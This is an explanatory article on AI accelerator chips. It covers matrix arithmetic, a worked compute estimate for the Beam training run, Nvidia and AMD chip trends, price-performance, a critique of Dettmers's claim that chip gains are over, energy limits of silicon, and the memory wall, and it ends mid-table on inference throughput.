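# Chip performance and chip supply as limits on progress in artificial intelligence

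## What AI chips do and who makes them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic inside neural networks, the type of program behind chatbots, image generators and coding agents. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin series, AMD's Instinct series, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium train and run nearly all leading models. Nvidia supplies more of that computing power than all its rivals combined. The heads of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

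If Nvidia and AMD made chips ten times as fast, or ten times as many of them, AI developers could train a given model in roughly a tenth of the time, or a much larger one in the same time. They could also answer far more requests from users. The chips would not provide new text to train on, and they would improve training methods only indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments. Some philosophers and computer scientists also doubt that any quantity of arithmetic amounts to understanding. There is still dispute over how much of what current models lack could come from better or more plentiful chips.

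### From neural networks to matrix multiplication

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another over many steps. In the simplest kind of step, a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights are the network's parameters, which training sets and which normally stay fixed afterwards. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M parameters, and running it once takes N × M multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2 × N × M floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, gives this rule in its methods guide *Estimation*. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, as in a well-known 2017 language model, has about 4.2 million parameters and takes about 8.4 million FLOP to run once.

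If the inputs are written as a row and the parameters as a grid, this calculation is a matrix multiplication. Other kinds of layer differ in detail, but a deep learning model is still "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online guide for engineers *How To Scale Your Model*. The 4,096 sums in the example do not depend on one another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can work on them all at once. Accelerators are designed mainly to pack in such units and keep them busy. Another chapter, *How to Think About TPUs*, describes Google's chip as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in the same package so that parameters reach the arithmetic units quickly.

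Buyers compare chips by rated speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that analysts now use as a unit of measure, is rated at about 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the 8.4 million FLOP of the example layer would take less than nine billionths of a second. Each rating is for a particular number format, which sets how many bits store each number. The H100 figure is for BF16, a 16-bit format. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but makes the arithmetic less precise.

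### Tokens, training and inference

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and today's leading models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, each token draws information from other tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and it accounts for about two thirds of the parameters and arithmetic (Patel and Singh, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Because each token draws on all the earlier ones, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Designers have ways to reduce this computation. For example, Beam, which Reflection AI released in November 2026, restricts five of every six attention layers to a window of 512 tokens.

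During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and traces the error backwards through the layers to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice that, which gives the usual rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Inference is running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about a third as much computation as in training, but every request requires new computation. Unlike in training, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. Inference speed therefore depends more on the speed of the memory than on the speed of the arithmetic.

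Developers spend heavily on both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training on one side and inference for its users on the other. These categories overlap, because training now includes a good deal of inference. After its first training stage, Beam went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. That stage took about four weeks on some 10,500 chips. Roughly 80% of the hardware ran the model to produce attempts, and the rest adjusted its parameters.

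### One training run, worked through

The computing power that goes into a training run is the product of four quantities:

**computing power (FLOP) = number of chips × rated FLOP/s × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve on the actual job. Developers of the largest models seldom publish all four numbers, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has them. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell series, and Reflection AI takes its rated speed as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16. While the job was running, the chips averaged 18% of that. Crashes forced 103 recoveries, and the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work, so only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived into the final model. Multiply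 18% by 77% and the overall utilisation is about 14%:

6,144 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.139 × 1,892,000 seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a second estimate. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so each token uses only 23.4 billion parameters. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth, which is good agreement for this kind of calculation. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it expects to be within a factor of three. Beam is mid-sized by current standards. The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings, for the 2025 model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 150 times as much.

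Utilisation is the term most likely to make an estimate wrong. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 chips. Beam's pretraining took three weeks but would have taken about three days at full rated speed, so its utilisation was roughly 14%. Assuming 30% would have given an estimate more than double the correct one, so it is better to count operations whenever a developer publishes the size of the model and its data.

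The same identity gives a first idea of what newer chips are worth. Nvidia rates its current Rubin chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, or 4 PFLOP/s, and AMD rates its Instinct MI455X, which it launched in July 2026, at 5 PFLOP/s. With 6,144 chips and Beam's utilisation, the pretraining run would come out like this:

| Chip | Rated speed in BF16 (PFLOP/s) | Days for Beam's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
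| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 50 |
| Nvidia GB300 (the chip Reflection AI used) | 2.25 | 21.9 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 12 |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | 5 | 10 |

Assuming equal utilisation favours some chips over others, but it is hard to know in advance which, since utilisation depends on memory, networking and software as well as on the chip. The number format makes a bigger difference than the choice between Nvidia and AMD. In FP8, an 8-bit format, Nvidia rates Rubin at 17.5 PFLOP/s, more than four times its BF16 speed, and AMD rates the MI455X at 20.1 PFLOP/s. A run that did all its arithmetic in FP8 at Beam's utilisation would finish in under three days on Rubin. Reflection AI instead kept most of the arithmetic in BF16 and used a 32-bit format for the parts most sensitive to rounding.

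Rubin's largest published figure, 50 PFLOP/s, applies to inference in a 4-bit format and assumes that the chip can skip many of the numbers because they are zero. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a very large mixture-of-experts model within a month on a quarter of the chips that an earlier Blackwell system, the GB200, would need, so each chip would have to do four times the useful work. Rubin's BF16 rating is less than twice that of the GB300, so most of the projected gain would have to come from lower precision, better utilisation or both. This is still a projection, and nobody has yet published a run like Beam's on Rubin.

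### Who designs the chips and who manufactures them

By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but more than 66% of the computing power, because its chips are faster than average. Google was second by volume, mostly with TPUs for its own data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei have smaller shares. American export controls cut Huawei off from the usual manufacturers, so it relies on a separate supply chain.

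Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips and send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the HBM, the most expensive component, and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then joins memory and processor in one package using CoWoS, its advanced packaging method. AMD's MI455X, for example, combines silicon from two of TSMC's newest processes, 320 billion transistors in all, with twelve stacks of HBM. The technical review *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Chips and Cheese, 2026) identifies the packaging as a variant of CoWoS. TSMC and the memory makers buy their most complex machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns onto silicon.

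Nvidia and AMD have no factories of their own to expand, so to make more chips they have to place larger orders with TSMC and the memory companies, which also supply their competitors. If AMD doubled its sales next year while TSMC's output of AI chips stayed the same, much of AMD's gain would come at the expense of other chip designers, and AI developers as a group would have little more computing power than before.

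AI developers often own almost no chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Chips and time on them make up 54–62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown, so a change in the price or supply of chips quickly affects their budgets.

### What "hardware is the limit" can mean

People who say that hardware limits AI may be making any of three claims, and they often support one with evidence for another.

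People who say chips limit AI progress may mean that chips will stop improving, so that a dollar buys no more FLOP/s next year than it does this year. That has not happened yet. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The worry is that this growth won't last, since part of it came from shrinking number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and developers cannot shrink them many more times.

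People who say that chips limit AI progress may mean that the industry makes too few of them. This could be true even if each new generation of chips were much better than the last. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used to train the largest language models has been growing about 5-fold a year. Developers have therefore been using a rising share of the supply for single training runs or running them for longer. Patel and Singh report that the International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to last at least until the end of 2027. Building more factories can relieve this kind of shortage, given enough money and time.

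Or they may mean that more computing power stops helping. That claim is about the effect of computing power, the product of the four terms in the identity, rather than about any one term. Developers rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power. People who say returns have run out mean that lower error, or whatever else the formulas predict, no longer leads to better models. Sceptics like to cite Grok 4. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, as the news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspected that xAI's training methods had fallen behind, in which case Grok 4's results are weak evidence about the returns to computing power.

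Reflection AI found that Beam's scores kept rising as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. The case for more chips is weaker for pretraining, which used 23.8 trillion tokens but only 13.7 trillion distinct ones. Reflection AI went through its computer code 2.3 times on average and its scientific and technical text 2.1 times, while leaving some of its multilingual web text unused. With ten times the chips, it could have repeated the code and scientific text more often or trained a larger model on them, but it would not have had more of either.

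## How fast AI chips improve and whether the gains are ending

Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, can do 9.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Rubin, Nvidia's chip for 2026, can do 130 trillion, or 14 times as many. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, nearly 3,800 times the P100's 32-bit speed. The first ratio can suggest that chips have almost stopped improving, and the second that they are improving as fast as ever. Predicting the next few years requires knowing where the gains came from and whether designers can get more from the same sources.

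### Where the gains come from

The main ways to make a chip faster are to use smaller transistors, put more silicon into each package, run it at higher power, build circuits that do only matrix arithmetic, and use fewer bits for each number. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down the roughly 1,000-fold rise in a single chip's peak inference speed over about ten years, from Nvidia's K20X to the H100. He attributed it to four factors that multiply together: 16× from narrower number formats, 12.5× from more complex instructions, 2× from sparsity (skipping numbers that are zero), and 2.5× from better manufacturing, which included several generations of smaller transistors.

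The complex instructions drive the matrix units. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in an older manufacturing process. The 16-bit multiplication and addition that follow take only 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that issues one instruction per operation uses 20 times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic. A matrix instruction needs the same 30 picojoules of preparation but sets off a whole block of arithmetic that uses 110 picojoules. Nvidia cannot repeat this gain, because eliminating the remaining preparation would save only about a fifth of the energy.

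Narrower formats work because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the circuit to about a quarter. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules, a 16-bit one 1.1, and an 8-bit integer one 0.2. Memory and wires shrink only by half at each step, so the gain for a whole chip is usually two to four times. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, compared with the same accelerators' 32-bit speed, matrix units were on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit floating point, 13 times in 8-bit integer and 18 times in 4-bit. Ordinary 32-bit speed was doubling every 2.3 years, so these steps equalled between three and nine years of normal progress.

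Rated speeds for Nvidia's and AMD's main data-centre chips show the same shift. The older figures come from Epoch AI's hardware database, and the latest come from Nvidia's Rubin datasheet and AMD's specification pages for the MI355X and MI455X. Epoch AI lists the GB300 at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, slightly above the figure Reflection AI used for Beam.

| Chip | Year | FP32 (trillion FLOP/s) | FP16 or BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 16-bit speed ÷ 32-bit speed |
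|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 9.3 | 19 | 2 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | 8 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 20 | 310 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 31 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 31 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 160 | 1,300 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 157 | 2,500 | 16 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 315 | 5,000 | 16 |

Nvidia's P100 had no matrix units, so its 16-bit speed was twice its 32-bit speed. Nvidia added them in the V100 a year later, and 16-bit speed rose more than sixfold while 32-bit speed rose 1.7-fold. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed per chip has grown 36% a year across all the chips in its database.

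Much of the recent growth in speed comes from larger chips. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a single die of 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Rubin joins two dies of the maximum size in one package, with 336 billion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. That is 4.2 times as many transistors for 4.0 times the 16-bit speed, so speed per transistor has barely changed, at about 12,000 16-bit operations per second. The H100 draws 700 watts, and a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet assumes 1,800 watts for each Rubin. On those figures, Rubin does 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100 did four years earlier.

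Rubin's advantage over the H100 is larger in FP8, where it is nearly nine times as fast, with twice the speed per transistor and 3.4 times the speed per watt. Rubin is faster in 16-bit because it is bigger, and it gains more in 8-bit because Nvidia also devoted a larger share of the chip to 8-bit arithmetic.

AMD has made the same choice. The transistor count rose 1.7-fold from the MI355X to the MI455X, from 185 billion to 320 billion. AMD's white paper, *AMD CDNA 5 Architecture*, gives a gain of up to four times for the 4-bit and 8-bit formats and up to two times for the rest. To fit everything in, AMD mounts eight small compute dies on top of two larger ones that hold cache memory. According to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*, TSMC makes the compute dies with its 2-nanometre process and the cache dies with an older 3-nanometre one. AMD therefore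 pays for the newest transistors only in the dies that do the arithmetic.

Nvidia's next step is again to use more silicon. According to the notes of Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in 2025 as a package of four maximum-size dies rated at 100 PFLOP/s for 4-bit calculations (a PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s). Rubin has two such dies and is rated at 50 PFLOP/s on the same basis, so the speed per die is the same.

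A larger package helps the buyer only if silicon gets cheaper. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk reported that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre generation, and had risen since. A chip with four times the transistors therefore costs about four times as much to make, and the buyer pays proportionally more unless the maker accepts a smaller margin.

Buyers also need to check which number formats a company is comparing. AMD advertised the MI355X as 3.85 times as fast as its predecessor, the MI325X, but according to an earlier AMD white paper, that figure compares the new chip's 4-bit speed with the old chip's 8-bit speed. In the same format, the new chip was a little under twice as fast.

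### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is a better measure than speed per chip, since a buyer can always buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates it from 24 accelerators by dividing the total computing performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that few people bought therefore have little effect on the estimate. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. A line fitted through the twelve quarters gives a growth rate of 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

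The growth was uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because most of the money went on H100s, whose price hardly moved. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025. The fitted line therefore covers only one change of generation, and its interval doesn't show whether the next change will be as large. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. Cheap Google chips don't explain the rise, because in Epoch AI's table the growth from the A100s and H100s of early 2023 to Nvidia's sales at the end of 2025 is about 46% a year.

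To keep narrower number formats from inflating the result, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations a second or 1,980 trillion FP8 operations, and both products come to about 16 quadrillion bit-operations a second. Doubling a chip's operations per second by halving the width of its numbers would not raise its score, so narrower formats alone cannot produce the 49%.

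Bit-operations per second, a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its number format, only partly correct for the gains from lower-precision formats, because halving the bits now more than doubles the speed. Rubin's 4 PFLOP/s in FP16 equals 64 quadrillion bit-operations per second, while its 17.5 PFLOP/s in FP8 equals 140 quadrillion. A developer who trains in FP16 therefore gets less than half of the higher figure.

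Epoch AI's longest comparison contains the same effect. In 2025 dollars the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and has roughly 200 times its performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. But 200 times the P100 is some 60 quadrillion bit-operations a second, and the GB300's 16-bit rating accounts for only 40 quadrillion. The rest must come from its 4-bit speed. The result depends heavily on the format:

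| Measure of speed | GB300 against P100 | Performance per dollar, GB300 against P100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | 8.6× | 1.6× |
| FP16 | about 130× | about 24× |
| Epoch AI's bit-operations | about 200× | about 37× |

The FP32 line understates what engineers could have done, because Nvidia stopped devoting much chip area to 32-bit arithmetic once AI developers no longer wanted it. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, which also covered cheaper graphics cards, 32-bit performance per dollar was doubling every 2.1 years.

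The way Epoch AI measures prices also distorts comparisons of performance per dollar. For Nvidia and AMD chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes the designer's profit. For Google and Amazon, which did not sell their chips, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 and 2.5 times as much as a GB300, but outside customers who rent one will not get it at that price. Epoch AI also gives most chips a single price for their whole life, so its figures leave out later discounts.

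All the speeds are peak ratings, not speeds on real jobs, and Nvidia's own documents do not always agree on them. Nvidia's preliminary datasheet for Rubin, dated June 2026, gives a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, while its product page lists 19.2 with the same arithmetic ratings. The calculation does not include electricity.

### Dettmers's argument that the gains are over

Tim Dettmers's essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) makes the best-known case against further improvement. Dettmers is a computer scientist whose research on running language models with fewer bits influenced the formats that chip makers adopted. He argues that developers will soon be unable to pay for larger models, though he believes that larger models do perform better.

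Dettmers argues from physics that useful computation requires both local arithmetic and moving information to it from elsewhere. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient but help far less with moving data, so memory takes up ever more of the chip. Dettmers thinks that a designer could easily put ten exaFLOP/s (ten thousand PFLOP/s) on one chip, but that nobody could supply data fast enough to use it. Dettmers also argues that the transformer is already close to the most efficient way to combine local arithmetic with distant information, which leaves little to gain from a better architecture.

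Dettmers then argues from a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. In a mature field, most new ideas refine old ones, so each equal improvement takes a multiple of the resources needed for the one before. His example is particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have mostly ruled theories out.

Dettmers writes that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that all gains since then have come from features a designer can add only once: 16-bit precision, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit precision. He argues that 4-bit precision completes the list, because any other format would trade memory use against speed, and concludes that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". He expects the remaining gains, from better engineering of whole racks of chips, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

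Dettmers argues that developers used to pay roughly linear costs for linear gains because better GPUs offset the exponential cost of larger models. Without better GPUs, he argues, they pay the full exponential cost. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" from the end of 2025 before further improvements became physically infeasible. He adds that a superintelligent AI could not restore the trend by designing better chips, since there would be little left to improve.

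### The argument against the evidence of 2026

The claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 is wrong if taken literally. In Epoch AI's data, the A100, a 2020 design, has 0.65 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 has 2.33 times. That is a 3.6-fold improvement from the A100 to the GB300, all of it after 2018.

Part of this gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, one of the features Dettmers calls one-off. Counted by its 16-bit rating alone, the GB300 falls from 2.33 to about 1.55, and its lead over the A100 shrinks to 2.4-fold. None of the features on his list explains that remaining lead, because both chips have matrix units, 16-bit formats and high-bandwidth memory. Over five years, it amounts to growth of just under a fifth a year. That is well short of the 49% headline rate, and a developer who expects the headline rate to continue without narrower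 formats will be disappointed. It is still well above zero, even after any increase in Nvidia's profit margin.

The breakdown by Dally, who leads Nvidia's research, supports the idea that much of the gain came from one-off features. Number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity together accounted for a factor of 400 in the 1,000-fold gain. Matrix instructions can add little more. Designers also cannot halve the width of numbers many more times, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four.

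Dally draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures and expects fast progress to continue. In 2023 he proposed storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, and making wider use of sparsity. He also proposed giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that a few bits can cover the range the group needs. Nvidia built a test chip that does this and measured 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, against 9 trillion for the H100 in Dally's slides. A full-size product would show a much smaller advantage, because the test chip occupied 0.153 square millimetres, ran at low voltage and worked on 4-bit inputs of which half were zero, whereas the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. The idea has reached products such as AMD's MI455X, which lets blocks of 16 or 32 numbers share a scale factor. AMD says a finer version of this makes training in FP4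 practical.

Nvidia and AMD also got larger gains from existing number formats than Dettmers expected. AMD's MI355X already offered 4-bit arithmetic at about 10 PFLOP/s, and a year later the MI455X reached 40. Rubin's 4-bit speed is about 2.3 times the GB300's. Neither company introduced a narrower format to do this. Part of the gain came from larger packages and part from giving more of the chip to narrow arithmetic, which also has a limit. Rubin is now 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and the MI455X is 4 times as fast. Halving the bits shrinks a multiplier to about a quarter of its size, so there is little more to gain between those two formats. FP4 is still only twice as fast as FP8 on both chips.

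Early measurements of Rubin seem to be further evidence against Dettmers's claim that chips no longer improve. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported results from engineering samples running the language model DeepSeek R1. A rack of Rubin chips did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a rack of GB200s, the first Blackwell system, and 5 times as much per dollar. These gains are about half the roughly tenfold improvements Nvidia claims, but engineers were still tuning the hardware.

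The fivefold gain does fit a narrower reading of the essay. Rubin's 16-bit rating is only 1.6 times that of the GB200, so most of the improvement must come from narrower formats, faster memory, the network inside the rack and software. Dettmers expected rack-level gains to last into 2026 or 2027. The measurement covers only one model at inference, so it is weak evidence about 16-bit training, where the rated gain is smallest. The computer scientist Dan Fu, who replied to the essay, put more weight on how little of their rated speed existing chips achieve.

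Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling rests on the mistaken premise that better chips used to cancel out the cost of scaling. The computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year while performance per dollar has grown 49%, so developers have had to raise their spending about 3.4-fold a year. If chips had stopped improving, they would have had to raise it fivefold. Better chips have thus accounted for about a quarter of the growth in computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's 2023 study found a similar pattern in the previous decade, when better hardware played a modest role and larger budgets accounted for most of the growth. Dettmers is right that scaling at this pace cannot go on for long, but that would be true even if chips kept improving at 49% a year.

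### How far silicon is from its energy limits

A physical limit does exist, and it is a limit on energy. Every time a transistor switches or a wire changes voltage, the chip turns some energy into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the smallest amount that a 4-bit operation could ever take. CMOS is the transistor technology in all of today's mainstream processors. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

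**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up at a given voltage. For each quantity Ho and colleagues chose a range of values that an ideal future chip might reach:

| Quantity | Today | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
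| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | about ten times the minimum or more | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire (farads) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The lowest energy value for a switch comes from Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics under which erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times more than that to hold its state reliably. The figure of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch in each operation. Ho and colleagues found that leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, was small enough to ignore.

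If every quantity is at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires take about the same, which gives about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random many times. Their central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, because a high value for either switching or wire energy is enough to raise the total. They assume energy grows with the square of the bit width, which puts the limit for 16-bit operations at about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement could plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

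At 1,800 watts, Nvidia's Rubin does 2.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, about 130 times below the limit. At 4 bits, the gap is about 240-fold, because Rubin gains less speed from narrow formats than the square rule allows.

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that efficiency doubles about every two years. At that rate, chips would take about 15 years to improve 130-fold and reach the limit. From the H100 to Rubin, FP8 efficiency grew at close to that rate, but 16-bit efficiency grew only about 12% a year, which would put the limit more than 40 years away. In practice, how fast engineers can approach the limit matters more than the limit itself. Ho and colleagues cite the industry's roadmap, in which the spacing between transistor gates is projected to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

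*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit much closer, claiming that progress is already flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Current hardware contradicts that figure. At full rated speed, Rubin uses about 100 femtojoules for an FP8 operation and about 50 for an FP4 one. The paper cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their limit works out at about 0.2 femtojoules in 4-bit and 3.4 in 16-bit.

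Real systems use far more energy than either the ratings or the theory suggest. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for whole systems built on GPUs and TPUs, most of it spent moving data. Rubin's 16-bit rating works out to 0.45 picojoules per operation. Engineers can therefore save a lot of energy by moving data shorter distances, even if transistors stop improving.

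Ho and colleagues' 207-fold estimate covers only chips that work roughly as today's do. It leaves out analogue computing, optical connections, arithmetic done inside the memory, and reversible logic, which recovers the energy of each switch instead of turning it into heat. Brains are evidence that other designs can do better. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the human brain is between 30 and 3,000 times as efficient per joule as current AI hardware, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' estimate for silicon. The range is wide because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs.

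Physics still allows an enormous amount of computing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, uses Ho and colleagues' work to set an upper bound on the world's computing. Its most cautious version assumes an efficiency well below their central estimate and an energy supply equal to all the energy people use today, which gives 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year. That is about 160 million times the computation used to train Grok 4.

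Electricity prices will matter long before then. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. The same calculation for Rubin gives about $7,900. So far hardware has been most of the cost of computing, so cheaper or faster chips have made computing almost proportionally cheaper. But even if H100s had been free, the cost of owning and running one would have fallen only 11-fold. Any further reduction would have to come from cheaper electricity or from chips that do more computation per joule.

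## Why chips run below their rated speed

Reflection AI's GB300 chips averaged 18% of their rated speed while training Beam, and chips that answer users' requests often reach only a few per cent. The rating counts only arithmetic, so a chip reaches it only if numbers arrive as fast as its matrix units can multiply them. In most real jobs, they arrive much more slowly.

### The memory wall

A longer wire takes more energy to charge, and memory is millimetres away from the processor's multipliers, whose internal circuits are only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart. Patel and Singh put the energy for reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for a floating-point operation, though their figures are for an older manufacturing generation and ordinary memory. HBM uses less energy per bit because it is closer to the processor, but engineers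 have reduced the energy used for arithmetic faster than the energy used to move data, and they call the resulting gap the memory wall. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, surveyed designs from GPUs to experimental analogue chips and concluded that peak arithmetic speed alone is rarely the limiting factor.

Engineers estimate the effect with the roofline model:

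**attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it reads from memory. Rubin's peak is 17,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, and its datasheet gives a memory bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes a second. A program therefore has to do about 800 operations for each byte it reads to reach that peak. The figure for AMD's MI455X is about 860.

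Generating text for one user runs a chip far below its rated speed. For each new token, the chip reads every parameter from memory once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. In FP8 a parameter takes one byte, so the program does 2 operations per byte. Rubin's memory delivers at most 22 trillion bytes per second, which limits the chip to 44 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.25% of its rated speed.

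Batching improves this, because the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to many users' requests. Each request also brings data of its own, however. So that attention need not reprocess the whole text at every step, the chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token, the key-value cache, and reads all of them back for each new token. For Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens. One step on Rubin therefore has to read 70 GB of parameters plus 1.3 GB per request, which gives these ceilings:

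| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of Rubin's FP8 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 308 | 308 | 0.25% |
| 16 | 240 | 3,800 | 3% |
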